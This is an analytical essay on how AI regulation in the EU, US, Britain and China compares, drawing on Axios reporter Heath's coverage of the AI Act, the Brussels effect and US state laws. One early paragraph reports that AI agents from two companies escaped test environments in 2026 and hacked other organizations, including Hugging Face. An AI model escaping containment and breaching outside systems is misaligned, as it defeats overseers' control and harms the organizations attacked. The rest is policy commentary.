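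In *EU AI Act's staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality* (2025), Luca Bertuzzi, who had moved from Euractiv to the regulatory news service MLex, predicted that the rules for general-purpose models would be "toothless until August 2026" and that enforcement of the bans would depend largely on national laws. He added that privacy regulators might have to step in. The gap that Heath had expected to close in 2025 therefore lasted into 2026 as a gap in enforcement, and privacy regulators, which Heath had overlooked when he wrote of a "legal void", were best placed to fill it.

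The delay for general-purpose models was deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes a one-year period in which developers of the most advanced models had to comply with the rules but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The developers had to notify the Commission of these models and reduce the systemic risks. Most of them signed the code of practice.

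Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines. In October its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents from both companies had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked other organizations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU.

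*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened a formal one by 6 December 2026. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

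Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

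## How the coverage compared Europe with the United States and Britain

### Washington behind Beijing and Brussels

In May 2023 Heath compared how China, the EU and the United States were regulating AI. He wrote in Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* that the Biden administration was "behind both allies and adversaries on AI guardrails".

Heath added that while Washington talked, "Beijing and Brussels are actually delivering rights and mitigating risks". This overstated Brussels's progress, because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the AI Act and nobody in Europe had any rights under it. Beijing already had some rules in force, including one that had given Chinese users the right to turn off algorithms that recommend content to them since 2022. But Russell Wald of Stanford told Axios there was little chance that people in China could exercise their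 new rights at scale.

Much of the article explains why a government might want to regulate AI first. Heath argued that if China did, it could project its standards abroad and shape "lucrative and pliable markets". At home, clear rules would lead people to trust AI and so use it more. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET agreed that rules would build trust, but she expected them to push Chinese companies towards narrow business software and leave them struggling to advance the frontier of AI.

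Heath did not expect governments to agree on common rules. He signed the Axios newsletter of 30 May, whose lead item gave global AI regulation "zero chance" and predicted that changing this would probably take a catastrophe. If so, rules can only spread from one government to another, so it matters more which government writes them first.

### Second-mover advantages

On 15 June, the day after Parliament's vote, Axios published *Europe comes for Big Tech, again*, which is almost certainly by Heath. In it, he argued that the United States and Britain could learn from the EU's two years of work and its last-minute patch for generative AI, which gave both countries "the possibility of second-mover advantages".

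Heath described the British government as "desperate" to make its post-Brexit economy look more innovation-friendly than the EU. It also wanted London to be the headquarters of global AI regulation. These aims are compatible only if Britain leads through summits and voluntary agreements rather than through law, which is roughly what Prime Minister Rishi Sunak tried. Sunak opened London Tech Week by claiming "early or priority access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In October he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". According to the New Statesman, he hoped that light rules and public investment would attract the European headquarters of large AI companies.

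### When it helps to move first

The case for moving first rests on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, companies may apply EU rules to everything they sell because that is cheaper than running separate versions, or other governments may copy the law. Companies will apply the rules everywhere only if the European market is too big to abandon and the product is hard to split by region. The GDPR met these conditions fairly well. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

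The EU does not have to be first for this to happen, but it helps. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that an early EU law would make other governments less likely to pass incompatible ones. Companies would also have already paid the fixed costs of complying, so they would be more likely to keep following EU rules elsewhere, even if another government later wrote a law stricter in some respects. EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

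The argument for regulating second is that later legislators know more. The EU took advice from thousands of experts over three years, and Margrethe Vestager, its head of digital policy, called the resulting draft "future-proof", as Deccan Herald reported. ChatGPT was released after that, so a legislature that started work in 2023 could at least write its definitions with chatbots in mind. But in June 2023 other governments could learn only about drafting from the EU. No company had yet had to comply with the Act, so nobody knew which duties would work, and a government that wanted to find out would have had to wait until 2025 at the earliest.

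Heath did not compare the two arguments. They are compatible if the government that legislates later keeps the earlier law's basic design and fixes its faults, because the first government then gains influence and the second gets a better law. They conflict if the later government chooses an incompatible design and companies can cheaply sell a different product in each market.

Crum doubts that "race" is the right description. Regulators are deeply uncertain about AI, so he expects them to watch one another and copy what works. The scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call this experimentalist governance. The EU would then be one influence among several and would also borrow from other governments.

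### Could others undercut the EU?

The EU's head start was also shorter than it looked, because companies would not have to follow its rules for some time. Axios (2023) led its 1 November newsletter with Heath's report on President Biden's executive order, which would make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Heath thought the order could be enough to move the United States ahead in "the race to regulate AI", since the EU's rules would not take effect until 2025, but he warned that a later president could reverse it. In *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, published the same day, Pouget (2023) instead interpreted the order as a sign that Washington was an active partner in regulating advanced AI.

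On 11 December Heath wrote in Axios that the EU was "once again setting what could become worldwide regulatory standards", as it had on privacy. This was a common view, and *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) also called the Act potentially the most influential set of AI rules. Heath added that the delay left "plenty of room for the U.S. or others to undercut the EU's plans", for instance by introducing looser rules first.

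It is not obvious how looser rules would do this. An American law with fewer duties does not exempt OpenAI from the AI Act when it sells in Europe, and a company that meets the stricter law will often meet the looser one too. The effect would have to be indirect. Other governments might copy the American law, companies might keep their best products out of Europe, or the EU might face pressure to soften its own rules. Timing matters most for that pressure, since a law is easier to change before companies have spent money complying with it.

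### Schumer's objection and Tudorache's reply

In the same article, Heath cited Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who feared that EU-style laws would put American firms at a disadvantage against China. "The EU went too fast, now they have to pull back," Schumer had told reporters on 13 September after a closed meeting with technology executives, according to Axios (2023).

Schumer argued that only government could set guardrails, because some companies would otherwise "seek the lowest common denominator", according to the official transcript from that day, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He also cited China as a reason to act, warning in a speech that June that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI", as NTD's *Schumer Announces Framework for Regulating AI ‘Revolution’* reported.

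Tudorache visited Washington soon after the September meeting, and Axios asked him about Schumer's criticism. "We didn't go back and revise," he answered. He thought the EU had moved "just in time", and he expected the United States to end up with something similar, perhaps sector by sector. He doubted that the White House's voluntary commitments would be enough. He said the EU had relied on a voluntary code against online misinformation and realized six or seven years later that the code had achieved nothing.

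Tudorache overstated his case, because Parliament had revised the Act substantially that spring. But Parliament had added duties for foundation models, not pulled back. Schumer's remark better fits 2026, when the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

Heath's own reporting pointed to a gap in the argument about China. In May he had written that Chinese providers had to filter content and complete security assessments before launching products. An American law would therefore not necessarily burden US firms more than Chinese firms were already burdened. Heath did not mention the Chinese rules in December, and readers could easily have assumed there were none.

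China's record since then also weakens the objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, counted more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations there, including requirements for extensive vetting of models and training data before release. Chinese companies have still stayed close to the American ones. In May 2026, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cited a US Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Carnegie does not credit regulation for this progress, and the companies might have done better without it. Toner's prediction has held up in part, though American restrictions on chip exports could explain the remaining gap just as well as Chinese regulation.

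Heath's suggestion that early rules would win China markets abroad has less support. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes Chinese firms as arguably ahead in adoption across the Global South. It mentions their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not their regulatory experience. Beijing is nevertheless trying to shape the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that a Chinese vice minister promoted the country's role in UN-led work on AI in May 2026.

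### What Heath's Brussels background contributed

Heath's years in Brussels probably helped him reach people, though Maydell was not hard to reach. He quoted her from inside the negotiating room in June and went back to her in December for the enforcement timetable. MLex also published a long interview with her in September, *AI investors will shun Europe if rules are so 'perfect'* (Wallace and Newman, 2023), in which she urged colleagues not to make the Act "so burdensome or so uninviting" that investors leave.

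His background shows more in his attention to motives. In June he attributed the hurry to the coming elections and wrote that Vestager needed "a win" before her term ended, after "crushing court losses" in major antitrust and tax cases. This gave American readers a reason for the EU's behaviour beyond a general European preference for regulation.

Heath also explained delays in EU lawmaking well. In the newsletter of 18 December, Axios (2023) told readers that EU laws can take longer because politicians announce incomplete deals for political reasons. But a week earlier, Heath had called an incomplete deal "finalized".

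Despite his experience, Heath made two mistakes in the June article. He dated the 2024 European elections to May instead of June, which does little harm because the deadline was real either way. The more important mistake was calling Maydell "the Parliament's lead negotiator". As Wallace and Newman explain, the lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, and Tudorache, a Romanian centrist. Maydell was one of two negotiators for the centre-right European People's Party, so readers would have thought that a centre-right politician particularly concerned about investors spoke for the whole Parliament.

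Heath may have been too kind to the Commission because he had worked for it. In May he wrote of Brussels "delivering rights," and he tended to treat the government with the most rules as the leader. But his colleagues wrote in the same way. Ashley Gold called Europe "the first mover" in an August column (Axios, 2023), and in *How Europe is dominating tech regulation* (Axios, 2023) she predicted that the EU would continue to lead.

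Heath joked about Europeans "promising to poke around in other people's tech" and described EU officials as "in a self-congratulatory mode". This irony is not strong evidence of independence either, because Axios was already writing about the EU's "regulatory iceberg" in July 2022, before he joined.

Heath's choice of facts is better evidence of whether he was biased. He reported Vestager's defeats and ended his December article with Amnesty's attack on the deal. In June he contrasted the EU's objections to facial recognition with a case in which US agents used it to identify a man in Tennessee, whom they arrested on war crimes charges from Bosnia. A reporter trying to protect his former employer would probably have left some of this out.

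### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

So far, governments have copied the AI Act much less than they copied the GDPR. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The most detailed survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers the EU but not the United States or China. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

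The EU's vocabulary has therefore spread more widely than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, but the G7 and other bodies have also shaped how governments approach these models. The survey cannot show how much of the similarity is due to the EU.

It is harder to tell whether companies are applying the Act worldwide. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of it in the privacy documents of language model providers, and only Mistral mentioned it explicitly. This is weak evidence, because the Act's main duties for these companies concern documentation and safety, which a privacy policy is unlikely to mention. The rules for general-purpose models had also applied for only three months when the study appeared.

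Whether companies follow EU rules elsewhere depends mainly on whether they can comply separately in each market. Schwab and colleagues give arguments both ways. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they had little reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate, safer model for Europe would be expensive, so companies that signed the code might follow it worldwide.

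The second argument is stronger for the most powerful models, but only if the Commission demands changes to how they behave and not just better documentation. The Brussels effect looks much less likely for a recruitment tool, which a company can adapt or withdraw in one market.

### Washington, the states and Britain

The United States did try to undercut the EU, but not with the looser AI law Heath had imagined. CEPA recounts that President Trump revoked Biden's safety rules in January 2025, which confirmed Heath's warning about executive orders. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, the Trump administration urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Crum reports that American pressure and similar demands from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act in 2025.

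The 2026 delay was a partial retreat, though legislators gave late standards as the main reason and did not change the dates for general-purpose models. American pressure may have made a delay easier to accept, but it did not remove the rules that matter most to American developers.

Meanwhile, American states were passing their own AI rules. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. By May 2026, California and New York had laws requiring safety reports from AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported a similar bill in Illinois. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said enough big states acting together would "de facto create a national standard".

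Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, said in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* that he was "flattered" that California's SB 53 resembled the AI Act. The two laws are only partly similar. Schwab and colleagues note that SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that its central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. Biden's order used the same 10^26 figure, so California's legislators may have drawn on it as much as on the AI Act. Tudorache was partly right that American rules for the largest models would move closer to Europe's, but the change has come through the states and not through Congress.

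Britain has not yet used the advantage of regulating after others. The government left an AI bill out of its legislative programme in November 2023, although Sunak accepted that binding requirements would "likely be necessary" one day, according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI* reported that, six months after Sunak's summit, officials had begun drafting legislation.

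*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that regulating AI is difficult for Britain partly because its market is small enough that companies might leave to avoid strict rules, and partly because the Trump administration might treat British regulation of American models as overreach. The paper recommends aligning with international commitments and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems, so Britain would end up following Brussels. Britain still had no dedicated AI law in late 2026.
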